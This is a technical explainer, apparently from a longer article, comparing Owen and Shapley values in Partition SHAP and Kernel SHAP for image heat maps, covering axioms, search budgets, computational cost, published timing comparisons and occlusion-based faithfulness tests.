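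The dog score is the sum of the scores for {A, C} and {B, C}, minus the score for {A, B, C}. Ear B gets 1/2 from {B, C} under both trees. Its share of the subtracted score is 1/2 under the tree {A, C}, B, which leaves it with 0, but only 1/4 under the tree {A, B}, C, which leaves it with 1/4.

Owen and Shapley values are therefore equal for every tree if no interaction in the model involves more than two regions. SHAP's documentation guarantees this only for linear models, in which regions don't interact at all. Mayer and Wüthrich's condition for paired Kernel SHAP to be exact is also that no interaction involves more than two regions. So for models that meet this condition, paired Kernel SHAP and a complete run of Partition SHAP give identical values if they use the same regions and masking value.

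Larger interactions don't always make Owen values differ from Shapley values. Suppose a model recognises a dog only when four regions are all visible. Each region then has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the midline of the image leaves two regions on each side, each also has an Owen value of 1/4. If the dog stands further left, so that only its tail is on the right, the tail's Owen value is 1/2 and the other three regions get 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The Partition SHAP heat map therefore changes even if the model treats both pictures the same way.

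### What happens to the axioms

Owen also derived his value from axioms, and he and colleagues list five. Efficiency, additivity and the null player property (the dummy axiom) are the same as for the Shapley value. The other two, symmetry within groups and symmetry between groups, replace the Shapley value's single symmetry axiom.

This weakens symmetry. The Owen value guarantees equal credit to interchangeable regions only if they belong to the same group. It also guarantees equal totals for two groups that have the same effect when each is shown or hidden as a whole. Wiese notes that efficiency, additivity, the null player property and symmetry within groups determine the Owen value uniquely only when combined with symmetry between groups.

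*Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom* (Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, 2005) proves a counterpart for Owen values of Young's theorem, which does not assume additivity or the null player property. Owen values also satisfy consistency, because their weights are never negative.

Partition SHAP uses groups within groups, a case Eyal Winter covered in 1989. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya extended their theorem to this case. In the extended theorem, symmetry applies to two parts only if they belong to the same larger part at every higher level, which in a binary tree means only siblings. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and at most 25,088 of them are siblings. Partition SHAP can therefore give different credit to the two pixels in almost any pair, even if their roles are identical.

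Two pixels rarely make exactly the same change to every coalition, because a pixel's effect depends on its position and its neighbours. For this reason, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) consider this loss unimportant for images in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. But both values change smoothly with the scores, so two ears that are almost interchangeable would still get about 1/4 and about 0 under the tree {A, C}, B.

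Their case against the dummy axiom is weaker. Zhou and colleagues describe a group of pixels in which no single pixel ever changes the score but the group as a whole does. This is impossible, because revealing the group one pixel at a time would then change nothing at any step. They also propose a group version of the axiom, in which every pixel gets zero if its group as a whole never changes the score. The Owen value violates this version, although they present it as the only value that satisfies it along with their other axioms. Suppose region A alone raises the score by 1, and region B cancels this increase but does nothing else. Revealing both together never changes the score, yet A gets 1/2 and B gets −1/2. The ordinary dummy axiom still holds, because each region sometimes changes the score.

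### What a group receives

A group's total Owen value equals the Shapley value it would get if each group were a single player, a theorem that He and colleagues attribute to Winter. SHAP's documentation presents this property as an advantage. In the first dog tree, the ears are one group and the rest of the head is the other. Neither has any value alone, so each gets half the credit. Without grouping, the ears' Shapley values add up to only 1/3.

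The benefit is that a part's total never depends on images that show only a piece of it. If a model's output is erratic when an image shows only half an ear, this can distort how Partition SHAP divides credit within the ear but not the ear's total, as long as the tree keeps the ear in one part. With Kernel SHAP and small regions, it can distort both.

The axioms don't determine whether 1/3 or 1/2 is the better total for the ears. A person who thinks of a dog's head as a pair of ears plus a face may well prefer 1/2. But the axiom of symmetry between groups applies to whatever groups are chosen, so it is only as reasonable as the grouping. An axis-aligned tree groups pixels by position alone, so it will put an ear with the grass behind it if both are on the same side of a cut.

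### The adaptive search

Recursing down to every pixel would take too many forward passes, so Partition SHAP concentrates on the parts of the image where the score changes most. It keeps a list in which each entry pairs a part with a context (the other pixels that are visible when the part appears).

1. Run the model on the fully masked image and on the full one. The first entry is the whole image, with a weight of 1 and nothing else visible.
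2. Pick the entry with the largest weighted change in the score.
3. Run the model twice, with the context plus one child of the part and with the context plus the other child.
4. Replace the entry with four new ones, two for each child. One has the sibling hidden, the other has it shown, and each has half the old weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out or only single pixels are left.
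6. For each remaining entry, multiply the change by the weight and spread the result evenly over the pixels of the part. A pixel's attribution is the sum of everything it receives.

Two forward passes are enough for four new entries because the other two scores are already known. The algorithm has the score of the context $Q$ alone and of $Q$ with the whole part $T$, and the new passes add the scores of $Q\cup T_1$ and $Q\cup T_2$. The weighted changes of the four new entries add up to the change of the old one:

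$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(Q\cup T_1)-v(Q)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(Q\cup T)-v(Q\cup T_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(Q\cup T_2)-v(Q)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(Q\cup T)-v(Q\cup T_1)\bigr]=v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$$

Splitting a part redistributes credit within it without changing the total. The attributions therefore add up to the correct total whenever the search stops, but, as with Kernel SHAP, this is not evidence that they are accurate.

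Published descriptions of step 2 differ. The main text of *ShapBPT* says the algorithm splits the part with the largest total attribution, which would neglect parts that lower the score. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix orders entries by weight alone, which would work through the tree level by level. An older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* orders them by the absolute value of the weighted change, so it also prioritizes parts that strongly lower the score. This code treats each context separately, so it may split a rectangle when its sibling is visible but leave it whole when the sibling is hidden.

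The rule can overlook a part of the image if the effects within it cancel out. Suppose a rectangle contains an ear that raises the dog score by 0.3 and a wolf-like shadow that lowers it by 0.3. The net change is zero, so the search puts the rectangle at the end of the list. If the budget runs out before the search reaches it, the heat map shows nothing there, even though both regions affect the score.

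If the user asks for explanations of several classes at once, the code ranks each entry by the class whose score changes most, so the heat map for "dog" can also depend on which other classes are on the list. The code runs the model on batches of masked images. With a large batch, it chooses several entries to split before it has the scores from the first split, so the batch size can change the heat map when the budget is limited.

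By default, this code allows 500 forward passes. The full image and the fully masked image take two, leaving enough for 249 splits, far too few to reach most of the 50,176 pixels. Most of the heat map therefore consists of rectangles of uniform colour. If an unsplit rectangle is nine-tenths grass and one-tenth ear, the grass receives nine-tenths of the credit. The SHAP tutorial *Partition explainer* defends leaving credit on larger parts for images and text, where a contiguous piece of the input is a sensible unit, but says this may be undesirable for tabular data.

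### Budget error and tree effect

A Partition SHAP attribution can differ from the Shapley value for two separate reasons:

$$\text{estimate}-\text{Shapley}=(\text{estimate}-\text{Owen})+(\text{Owen}-\text{Shapley})$$

The gap between Partition SHAP's estimate and the Owen value comes from parts that the search hasn't split within its limited budget. The corresponding error in Kernel SHAP comes from random sampling. Both errors shrink as the budget grows, although not necessarily at every step. The gap between the Owen value and the Shapley value comes from the tree and stays the same at any budget.

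In the dog example, suppose the three regions have equal size and the tree groups A with C and leaves B separate. With four forward passes, the search makes only the first split. It assigns all the credit to A and C together and divides it evenly between them.

| Forward passes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/2 or 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 or 3/4 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

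With six passes, the search can split {A, C} either with B hidden or with B shown. Both entries have the same priority, so the library's code picks one at random. Splitting the entry with B hidden leaves the attributions at 1/2, 0 and 1/2, while splitting the other gives 1/4, 0 and 3/4. The search finishes at eight passes, which removes the budget error. By then the distance from the Shapley values, summed over the three regions, has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3, and more passes would not reduce it.

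*ShapBPT* includes an experiment that replaces the neural network with an artificial score, the share of an object's pixels that are visible. Each pixel of the object adds the same amount in every context, so all trees give the same Owen values, and these equal the Shapley values. At 100, 500 and 1,000 forward passes, a tree that follows the picture's colours and shapes still scored better than the axis-aligned tree. The whole difference must come from parts of the image that the search had not yet split. So when one tree scores better than another at a fixed budget, that is not evidence that its Owen values are closer to the Shapley values.

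Repeating the calculation reveals much of Kernel SHAP's error. It doesn't reveal Partition SHAP's error, because Partition SHAP gives the same heat map every time if the model and settings stay the same, apart from ties in the search. A user can instead check the error from a limited budget by doubling the budget and seeing whether the heat map changes, but this doesn't show the effect of the tree. Teneggi and colleagues point out that approximations of this kind have results for large budgets but no guarantee of accuracy for a small number of model evaluations.

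The tree effect would disappear if the algorithm averaged over enough different trees. The dog example has three possible trees, and the mean of their Owen values is 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which are exactly the Shapley values. This works for a tree of any shape if the average covers every way of assigning regions to its leaves, because every order of revealing the regions then has equal weight. But most of those trees would group pixels from opposite corners of the image. The calculation would lose the blocks that reduce Partition SHAP's computation, and each new tree would need more forward passes.

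Measuring the tree effect on a real image model requires exact Shapley values, like those Fumagalli and colleagues computed for up to 16 regions. Exact Owen values for any tree over the same regions would need no further forward passes, since they use some of the same scores with different weights.

The wording in research papers can hide the difference between Owen values and Shapley values. *ShapBPT* introduces its values as the "Owen approximation of the Shapley values" and then calls them Shapley values, although its appendix states that the two are not equal. The word "approximation" also suggests that more computation would remove the error. It would remove the error that comes from leaving parts unsplit, but not the error that comes from using the tree.

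### Do SHAP's explainers agree with unlimited computation?

SHAP's tutorial on the Partition explainer states that the Exact, Permutation and Partition explainers all give the same answer with an infinite budget. This holds when all three use the same tree of grouped features, which the tutorial's previous sentence says the Exact and Permutation explainers can also follow. All three then compute Owen values, so their agreement doesn't imply that Partition SHAP would eventually arrive at the Shapley values.

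Another SHAP tutorial, *Exact explainer*, shows that the difference comes from the tree. It runs the same explainer twice on a model that predicts income. The explainer computes Shapley values when the masker, the component that hides features, treats them as independent, and Owen values when the masker supplies a tree. For the dog, an Exact explainer without a tree would give ear B 1/6, while a complete run of Partition SHAP with the tree {A, C}, B would give it 0. Kernel SHAP isn't in the list of explainers that agree. Its standard form uses no tree, so its estimates would approach 1/6.

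The income tutorial reports that the two sets of values are strongly similar and that the differences are generally not large for tabular data. Its evidence is a comparison of plots for one dataset with a dozen features. The tutorial's tree groups features that carry similar information about income, while an axis-aligned tree groups pixels regardless of what they show, so the result can't be extended to images.

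Even with a shared tree, Partition SHAP can give different values if the user changes its "fixed_context" setting. By default, it evaluates each part both with its sibling hidden and with its sibling shown. Setting "fixed_context" restricts it to one of the two, which saves forward passes. The code then assigns the credit for interactions between siblings to the larger part containing both and spreads it evenly over that part's pixels. With siblings always shown, the tree {A, C}, B gives each ear 0 and the rest of the head 1, the same result as hiding one region at a time in the full image. These aren't Owen values, even with a larger budget.

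## How much computation does each method need?

Both methods run the model as many times as the user allows, so neither has a running time of its own. For a budget of $N$ forward passes, the time is

$$\text{time}=\text{setup}+N\times(\text{masking}+\text{model})+\text{final calculation}$$

During setup, Kernel SHAP segments the image into superpixels, and Partition SHAP builds its tree. Filling masked regions with grey takes almost no time, but blurring or inpainting them can take longer. In the final calculation, Kernel SHAP fits a regression, and Partition SHAP sums over the remaining entries.

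With superpixels, the regression requires negligible computation. For 50 regions and the SHAP library's default of 2,148 samples, it takes a few million multiplications, while a single pass through ResNet-50 takes about four billion. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image were its own region, the regression would need a matrix with 50,176 rows and columns, which would take up about 20 gigabytes of memory.

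The time per pass depends on the model and on how many masked images the graphics card can process at once. Kernel SHAP can draw all its coalitions in advance, so it can fill every batch. Partition SHAP needs the scores from one split to choose the next, and its first split requires only two passes, so it can't use large batches from the start.

### A complete run of Partition SHAP

According to the SHAP library's documentation, the computation needed for a complete run is quadratic in the number of features if the tree is balanced. *ShapBPT* gives it as order $4^d$ for a balanced tree of depth $d$. The two agree because a balanced tree with $d$ levels of cuts has $n=2^d$ leaves, so $4^d=(2^d)^2=n^2$.

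The exact number follows from the search described earlier. After $k$ levels of cuts, the image has $2^k$ parts, each with $2^k$ contexts. The search therefore has $2^k\cdot2^k=4^k$ entries to split at that level, and each split takes two passes:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}2\cdot4^k=\frac{2(4^d-1)}{3}$$

The fully masked image and the full image add two more passes.

| Regions | Passes to split everything | All coalitions |
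|---|---|---|
| 16 | 170 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 682 | 4.3 billion |
| 256 | 43,690 | about $10^{77}$ |

This takes far fewer passes than computing exact Shapley values, but doubling the number of regions still quadruples the number of passes. Treating each pixel of a 224 by 224 image as its own region would take about 1.7 billion passes, or 19 days at a thousand passes a second.

The saving depends on how balanced the tree is. If every cut separated one leaf from the rest, the only part left to split at level $k$ would have $2^k$ contexts. The total number of model evaluations, including those for the full and fully masked images, would be exactly $2^n$, the same as for exact Shapley values. An axis-aligned tree is always nearly balanced. A tree that follows the image's colours could become lopsided, so the merging rule in *ShapBPT* penalises large areas, which helps keep the tree balanced.

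The recommended number of passes in the SHAP library is 300 to 500 per image. If the search went through the tree level by level, 300 passes would let it reach all 16 regions at the fourth level, each 56 by 56 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and make a quarter of the splits that lead to 32 regions. With 500 passes, it would make almost two thirds of those splits. Any finer detail in the heat map comes from the adaptive search, which leaves some regions whole to split others further.

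### One small object

Suppose that one small object raises the score by the same amount whatever else is visible, and that nothing else in the image matters. The adaptive search never needs to split a part without the object. But the part that contains the object changes the score equally in every context, so the search has to split it once for each context, and the number of contexts doubles with every cut. With 500 passes, the search completes seven cuts and most of the eighth, which narrows the object to a region of about 14 by 14 pixels.

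Teneggi and colleagues avoid this doubling with a method of their own, h-Shap (short for Hierarchical Shap), which considers only one context for each part:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and treat them as the players of a small game.
2. Run the model on all 16 coalitions of the quadrants and compute their exact Shapley values.
3. Discard every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold.
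4. Repeat the procedure inside each remaining quadrant, with the rest of the image hidden.
5. Stop at a minimum region size and give all the surviving regions equal credit.

Each node of this tree requires 16 passes. If $k$ leaves of the tree are relevant, the total is at most $16k\log_4n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. The next table shows how many passes each method needs to narrow down the location of the single object. The Kernel SHAP numbers are for square patches of the same size over the whole image, and are the smallest number of passes for which the regression has a unique solution.

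| Times quartered | Region side in a 224-pixel image | h-Shap | Partition SHAP | Kernel SHAP, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 56 | 32 | 32 | 17 |
| 3 | 28 | 48 | 128 | 65 |
| 4 | 14 | 64 | 512 | 257 |
| 5 | 7 | 80 | 2,048 | 1,025 |

Partition SHAP needs less computation than h-Shap at first but 25 times as much after five rounds. Kernel SHAP's minimum number of passes would give exact values here because the score is a sum of separate contributions. A real model has interactions, so Kernel SHAP would need many more.

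h-Shap's pruning rests on an assumption from multiple instance learning, a setting in which an image counts as positive if at least one piece of it is positive. A blood smear, for example, shows an infection if it contains at least one infected cell. If the model gives 1 whenever any relevant pixel is visible and 0 otherwise, an irrelevant quadrant can't contain a relevant part, and hiding the rest of the image loses no information. All $k$ relevant pixels then have a Shapley value of $1/k$, and Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap recovers these values exactly if it goes down to single pixels.

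The dog's head breaks this assumption, because the model needs both an ear and the rest of the head. Once h-Shap enters a quadrant that contains only the rest of the head, both ears are hidden and nothing in the quadrant can raise the score. The same problem occurs in blood smears if the regions are too small. In an example with malaria cells, the heat map failed at patches of 5 by 5 pixels because the model can't recognise a cell from a fragment. h-Shap also discards all parts with negative values, so it can't show what lowered the score.

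In an appendix, Teneggi and colleagues compare h-Shap with Partition SHAP on synthetic images of 100 by 120 pixels that contain one or six crosses. They give Partition SHAP at most 16, 32, 64 or 500 passes. They describe Partition SHAP's cost as quadratic in the number of features and h-Shap's as logarithmic, but these costs rest on different assumptions. The quadratic cost is for splitting everything, while the logarithmic one assumes that only a fixed number of leaves are relevant. Without pruning, h-Shap's cost would grow in proportion to the number of regions. For 256 regions, it would visit 85 nodes and use 1,360 passes. Partition SHAP would need 43,690, mostly because it includes contexts that h-Shap leaves out.

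### Larger images

In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tested both methods on images ranging from 224 pixels a side to microscope slides with billions of pixels. They also worked out how the number of passes grows with the image side $L$ if the regions keep a fixed size in pixels. For Kernel SHAP, the number grows as $L^2$, because an image has $(L/c)^2$ patches of side $c$ and the regression needs at least about one sample per patch. With 32-pixel patches, that means at least about 49 samples at 224 pixels a side and 65,536 at 8,192 pixels.

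The reported amount of computation for Partition SHAP and h-Shap is $k\log L$, where $k$ is the number of relevant nodes at each level of the tree. If $k$ stays the same, doubling the image's width and height adds a constant amount of computation, because it adds one level of quartering, or two cuts.

That description is reasonable for h-Shap, but it underestimates the cost of Partition SHAP unless $k$ counts a part again for every context in which the search splits it. In the example with one small object, this number doubles with every cut, so two extra cuts quadruple the number of passes, which is $L^2$ growth again. To narrow the object down to 8 pixels in an 8,192-pixel image, h-Shap would need 160 passes and Partition SHAP about 2.1 million. Danese and colleagues note that $k$ itself can grow as fast as $L^2$. *ShapBPT* likewise describes the cost of reaching a given depth as exponential,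 even with the adaptive search.

In practice, users rarely keep the regions at a fixed size. Danese and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP with 50 superpixels and 1,002 passes on images ranging from 224 by 224 pixels to whole slides. This gives less detailed explanations for larger images, since an average superpixel covers about 1,000 pixels in the smallest images and 1.3 million in an image of 8,192 by 8,192. Each pass also takes longer on a larger image. With the same number of passes, Kernel SHAP's running time rose by a factor of 6.3 from 4,096 to 8,192 pixels a side.

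h-Shap used only 64 passes on ordinary images of every size in these tests, because its regions grew with the image too. On a whole slide, where the search went down to much smaller regions relative to the image, it used 27,968. With a limit of 40,000 passes, it finished only 33 of 49 slides with tumours. A logarithmic bound is little help when many regions pass the threshold.

Building a tree that follows the contents of the image takes extra memory and time. Danese and colleagues point out that ShapBPT needs memory proportional to $L^2$ to build its tree. They projected that one whole slide would take about 1.8 terabytes of memory and at least 34 hours.

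### Why published speed ratios disagree

The same paper contains three comparisons of Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP, with very different results:

| Test | Kernel SHAP | Partition SHAP | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048-pixel images | 1,002 passes, 4.9 s | 5,000 passes, 846 s | Kernel SHAP, 173 times |
| One whole slide | 1,002 passes, 80.1 s | 500 passes, 2.4 s | Partition SHAP, 33 times |
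| Five slides, no stored features | 1,002 passes, 1.3 h | 500 passes, 53 min | Partition SHAP, 1.5 times |

On whole-slide images, Kernel SHAP took 80.1 seconds and Partition SHAP took 2.4. Kernel SHAP ran twice as many passes, but the remaining factor of 17 probably has more to do with the slide model than with either algorithm. This model cuts a slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, turns each into a list of features, and combines the features into one prediction. Computing the features takes most of the time. If a mask leaves a patch unchanged, the model can reuse its stored features, but if the mask covers part of a patch, the model has to process that patch again. Danese and colleagues mark Partition SHAP's time, but not Kernel SHAP's, as relying on stored features.

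The test without stored features supports this explanation. Each pass took about 4.7 seconds for Kernel SHAP and 6.4 seconds for Partition SHAP, so Partition SHAP finished first only because it ran half as many passes. These figures are estimates from 12 timed passes per method on each slide, but they are a better basis for comparing the algorithms than the headline times.

In another test, Danese and colleagues let several methods use stored features in the same way, with masks that hid only whole patches. Partition SHAP took 1.97 seconds for 500 passes, and LIME took 1.83 seconds for 1,000. Kernel SHAP wasn't included, but it would probably have taken about as long as LIME, because both hide random sets of superpixels. They had projected that 1,000 LIME passes without stored features would take 6,390 seconds on one slide, so the way the model handles masked patches changed the running time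 by a factor of about 3,500.

On the 2,048-pixel images, Partition SHAP ran five times as many passes as Kernel SHAP, and each pass took about 35 times as long. Danese and colleagues timed the whole call, including setup and masking, but give no breakdown. The extra time per pass probably comes from the library's tree, which goes down to single pixels and so has to track 4.2 million of them, while Kernel SHAP handles 50 superpixels. On the 8,192-pixel images, Partition SHAP ran out of memory. These problems come more from the software than from the Owen value, since a tree over 256 patches would avoid them.

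Budgets vary just as much elsewhere. With 50 superpixels, the SHAP library's default budget for Kernel SHAP is about four times its default for Partition SHAP, so comparing the two at default settings favours Partition SHAP. *ShapBPT* tests Partition SHAP with budgets spanning a tenfold range. Danese and colleagues used 5,000 passes for Partition SHAP on ordinary images, which also affects their faithfulness scores.

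The number of regions also affects how long Kernel SHAP takes. A budget of 1,000 samples provides 20 per region for 50 superpixels but only about 4 per region for 256 patches. Providing 20 samples per patch requires more than 5,000 passes, which makes Kernel SHAP about five times slower with the same algorithm. A speed ratio is informative only if both methods use the same model, masking and regions, and if it compares the time they need to reach the same accuracy.

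### MorphoSHAP's timings

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, report shorter times, for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their method, MorphoSHAP, uses connected light or dark shapes as regions and estimates their Shapley values with Kernel SHAP. They compare it with Kernel SHAP on 50 superpixels and with ShapBPT, which applies Partition SHAP's recursion to a tree based on the picture. The times are in seconds per image:

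| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ShapBPT | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with the slower ViT-B/16 added 0.93 seconds to Kernel SHAP, 0.10 to ShapBPT and 0.07 to MorphoSHAP, although the stated budget is 1,024 coalitions for every method of this kind. If each method had run 1,024 passes, the increases should have been about equal. Either the methods ran different numbers of passes, or some used the graphics card much more efficiently. The ratio of 0.82 to 0.29 is therefore weak evidence that Owen values are faster to compute.

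MorphoSHAP uses the same estimator as the Kernel SHAP entry, so its sixfold advantage might come from having fewer regions. An image with only seven shapes has 128 coalitions, and each needs to be run only once.

However, the paper's follow-up tests make the figure of 0.13 seconds hard to accept. Prabhakaran and colleagues varied how much two shapes may overlap before the method discards one. The average time rose from 1.68 seconds with the strictest setting (the text gives 1.86) to 7.59 seconds with the loosest. The standard setting took 3.09 seconds, about 24 times the 0.13-second figure.

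They attribute the difference to the insertion and deletion curves, which require extra passes to test the finished explanation. But another test varied only the sampling budget, so the shapes and the computation needed for the curves stayed the same. Going from 32 to 1,024 coalitions added 1.75 seconds, which is 13 times the supposed total for an explanation. Half of the images in these tests were satellite pictures, and the hardware may have been different, but neither obviously explains so large a gap.

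### Training a network to predict the values

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) reports much longer times. Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 (27 seconds per image) and 1,090 minutes for 1,000 images from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet (65 seconds per image). Hardware, software and settings have changed since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but such long times are why researchers looked for a way to avoid running a new regression for every image.

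FastSHAP trains a second neural network, the explainer, to look at an image and predict all its Shapley values in one pass. Training examples with known Shapley values would be far too expensive, so the explainer learns from Kernel SHAP's regression error instead:

1. Pick a training image, a class and a random coalition $S$, drawn with the same probabilities as in Kernel SHAP.
2. Let the explainer predict a value for every region.
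3. Run the original model on the masked image and compute the squared error for this coalition.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce this error, and repeat with other images and coalitions.

Kernel SHAP minimises this error separately for each image, while FastSHAP minimises its average over all images. Jethani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible explainer with enough data would reach the exact Shapley values, provided that its predictions satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires them to add up to the correct total. To meet this requirement, they divide the difference between the correct total and the sum of the predictions equally among the regions. They also prove that this correction always brings the predictions closer to the true Shapley values.

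The best evidence of accuracy comes from tabular data, on which Kernel SHAP could run to convergence. On datasets of news articles, census records and company bankruptcies, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy FastSHAP achieved in one pass.

By default, FastSHAP also replaces the original model with a surrogate, a network trained to reproduce the model's predictions from partly hidden inputs. The surrogate estimates the model's average prediction given only the visible regions, so the Shapley values differ from those defined by ordinary masking. FastSHAP can use ordinary masking instead, and on a marketing dataset its estimates were accurate with either approach.

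Training an explainer saves computation only if the user needs enough explanations of the same model. Suppose the explainer trains for 50 epochs on 10,000 images, with 32 coalitions per image in each epoch, the low end of what Jethani and colleagues used for tabular data. That takes 16 million passes through the original model, not counting the updates to the explainer. The same number of passes would produce about 7,400 Kernel SHAP explanations at the library's default budget, or 32,000 Partition SHAP explanations at 500 passes each.

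A learned explainer therefore makes sense for a service that explains every prediction of a model that seldom changes, but not for a researcher who wants to inspect a few dozen images. The user also can't improve a poor explanation of an unusual image by running the explainer again, because it will return the same values. Improving on them takes more computation with a method such as Kernel SHAP.

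## How do occlusion tests measure faithfulness, and what can they not show?

Researchers don't know in advance which pixels a model relies on, so they have no correct heat map to compare an explanation with. In an occlusion test, they instead hide or reveal the regions that the explanation ranks highest, run the model on the altered image and check whether its score changes as the explanation implies. The resulting faithfulness measurement depends on the heat map, but also on the masking value, the order in which regions are hidden or revealed, and how much is changed at each step.

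### Deletion and insertion

Deletion is a descendant of pixel flipping, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes as removing features from the most to the least relevant while monitoring the model's output. The usual procedure for images is:

1. Rank all pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Run the model on the full image and record the class score.
3. Replace the top 1 percent of pixels with the masking value, run the model again and record the new score.
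4. Continue with the next 1 percent until no pixel is visible.
5. Plot the scores and calculate the area under the curve.

Insertion works the other way round. It usually starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again from the highest attribution down. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a small area is good for deletion and a large one for insertion. With scores $p_0,p_1,\dots,p_K$ after each of $K$ equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives

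$$\text{area}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

In the tests by Danese and colleagues on 224 by 224 images, each step changes 502 pixels and each curve has 101 points. Testing one heat map by both insertion and deletion therefore takes about 200 forward passes, nearly half of Partition SHAP's default budget for producing the map. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get a single score.

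Some tests hide the least important pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve indicates a more faithful explanation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) hides up to 90 percent of the image this way, and *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) prefers this order because it captures redundant evidence better. With the same masking value, this test produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, so the two tests are not independent evidence.

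The SHAP library has its own versions of these tests, which SHAP's *Image Data Explanation Benchmarking* demonstrates on Partition SHAP. "Keep positive" is a form of insertion. It starts from a masked image and reveals regions from the most positive attribution down, so the score should rise quickly. "Keep negative" begins with the most negative attributions, which should hold the score down, so a low curve is good. This checks whether the regions coloured as evidence against the class really count against it, which ordinary insertion barely tests.

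### Tests that use the size of the attributions

Deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking of the pixels. muFidelity also uses the attributions themselves. It hides random sets of patches in the full image and compares the total attribution of each hidden set $T$ with the drop in the score:

$$\mu\text{Fidelity}=\operatorname{corr}_T\Bigl(\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i,\;v(N)-v(N\setminus T)\Bigr)$$

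The correlation is Spearman's, which compares ranks. It is 1 if a larger total always goes with a larger drop, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A similar test, Faithfulness Correlation, uses Pearson correlation instead. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) computes it over 100 random subsets, each with about 5 percent of the image's colour values.

Infidelity, for which lower scores are better, is stricter. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual drop, so the attributions must have the right size as well as the right order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) credit the measure to Yeh and colleagues in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

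### Scoring the dog's head

In the dog's head example, the score is 1 if the head (C) and at least one ear (A or B) are visible. Suppose a heat map ranks the regions C, A, B. Deletion hides the head first, and the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. Insertion reveals the head and then an ear, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1. With three steps, the areas are

$$\text{deletion}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+0+0\right)=\tfrac16,\qquad \text{insertion}=\tfrac13\left(0+\tfrac12+1\right)=\tfrac12$$

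The next table gives these scores for four sets of attributions from the earlier sections. For muFidelity and infidelity, the test hides each region once on its own and each pair of regions once.

| Attributions | Deletion | Insertion | muFidelity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.85 | 0.111 |
| Owen values, tree {A, B}, C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.87 | 0.125 |
| Owen values, tree {A, C}, B | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
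| Hiding one region at a time | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.167 |

Deletion and insertion can't distinguish the four maps, because all of them rank the head first and the order of the ears doesn't affect the score. Even the map that gives one ear a quarter of the credit and the other none gets the best possible score, as does the map that gives both ears zero.

The two tests also detect different mistakes. If a map ranks ear A above the head, the deletion score worsens to 1/2, but the insertion score stays at 1/2 because the head and one ear are still the first two regions to appear. The insertion score falls to 1/6 only when both ears come before the head.

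muFidelity and infidelity do separate the four maps, but they disagree about the best one. muFidelity puts the Owen values for the tree {A, B}, C slightly ahead, while infidelity puts the Shapley values first. The Shapley values' lead on infidelity follows from the definition. If the attributions add up to the correct total, the error in predicting a drop equals the error in predicting the score of the regions left visible. With three regions, all six coalitions have the same weight in Kernel SHAP's regression, so infidelity is the very quantity that the regression minimises. Winning this test shows that Kernel SHAP solved its own problem well.

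### Masked images look unlike real ones

When hiding pixels lowers the model's score, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the damage to the image itself. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the model's training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separated these effects by adding random masking to a pixel-flipping comparison, and found that isolated hidden pixels contribute to the drop regardless of what they showed.

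Danese and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They included a map of random numbers as a control, and on the network VGG16 it had a deletion score of 0.090, better than 11 of the 12 existing explanation methods in the comparison. Most of those methods highlight compact areas, so deletion leaves the rest of the picture intact at first, whereas deleting random pixels damages the whole picture from the first step. Deletion scores therefore favour speckled maps over blocky ones, which matters when comparing a method that uses 50 superpixels with one that can split the image into regions of a few pixels. The random map ranked at or near the bottom on insertion and muFidelity, as it should.

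Insertion has a different weakness. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far each masked image lies from the nearest normal image in the model's internal representation. For insertion, 80 percent of the area under the curve came from images far outside the normal range, while for deletion 80 percent came from images that were still fairly normal. They suspect that insertion mainly identifies explanations that quickly bring the image back into the normal range. Such explanations may not identify the evidence for a class, although one that restores a recognisable dog early probably does.

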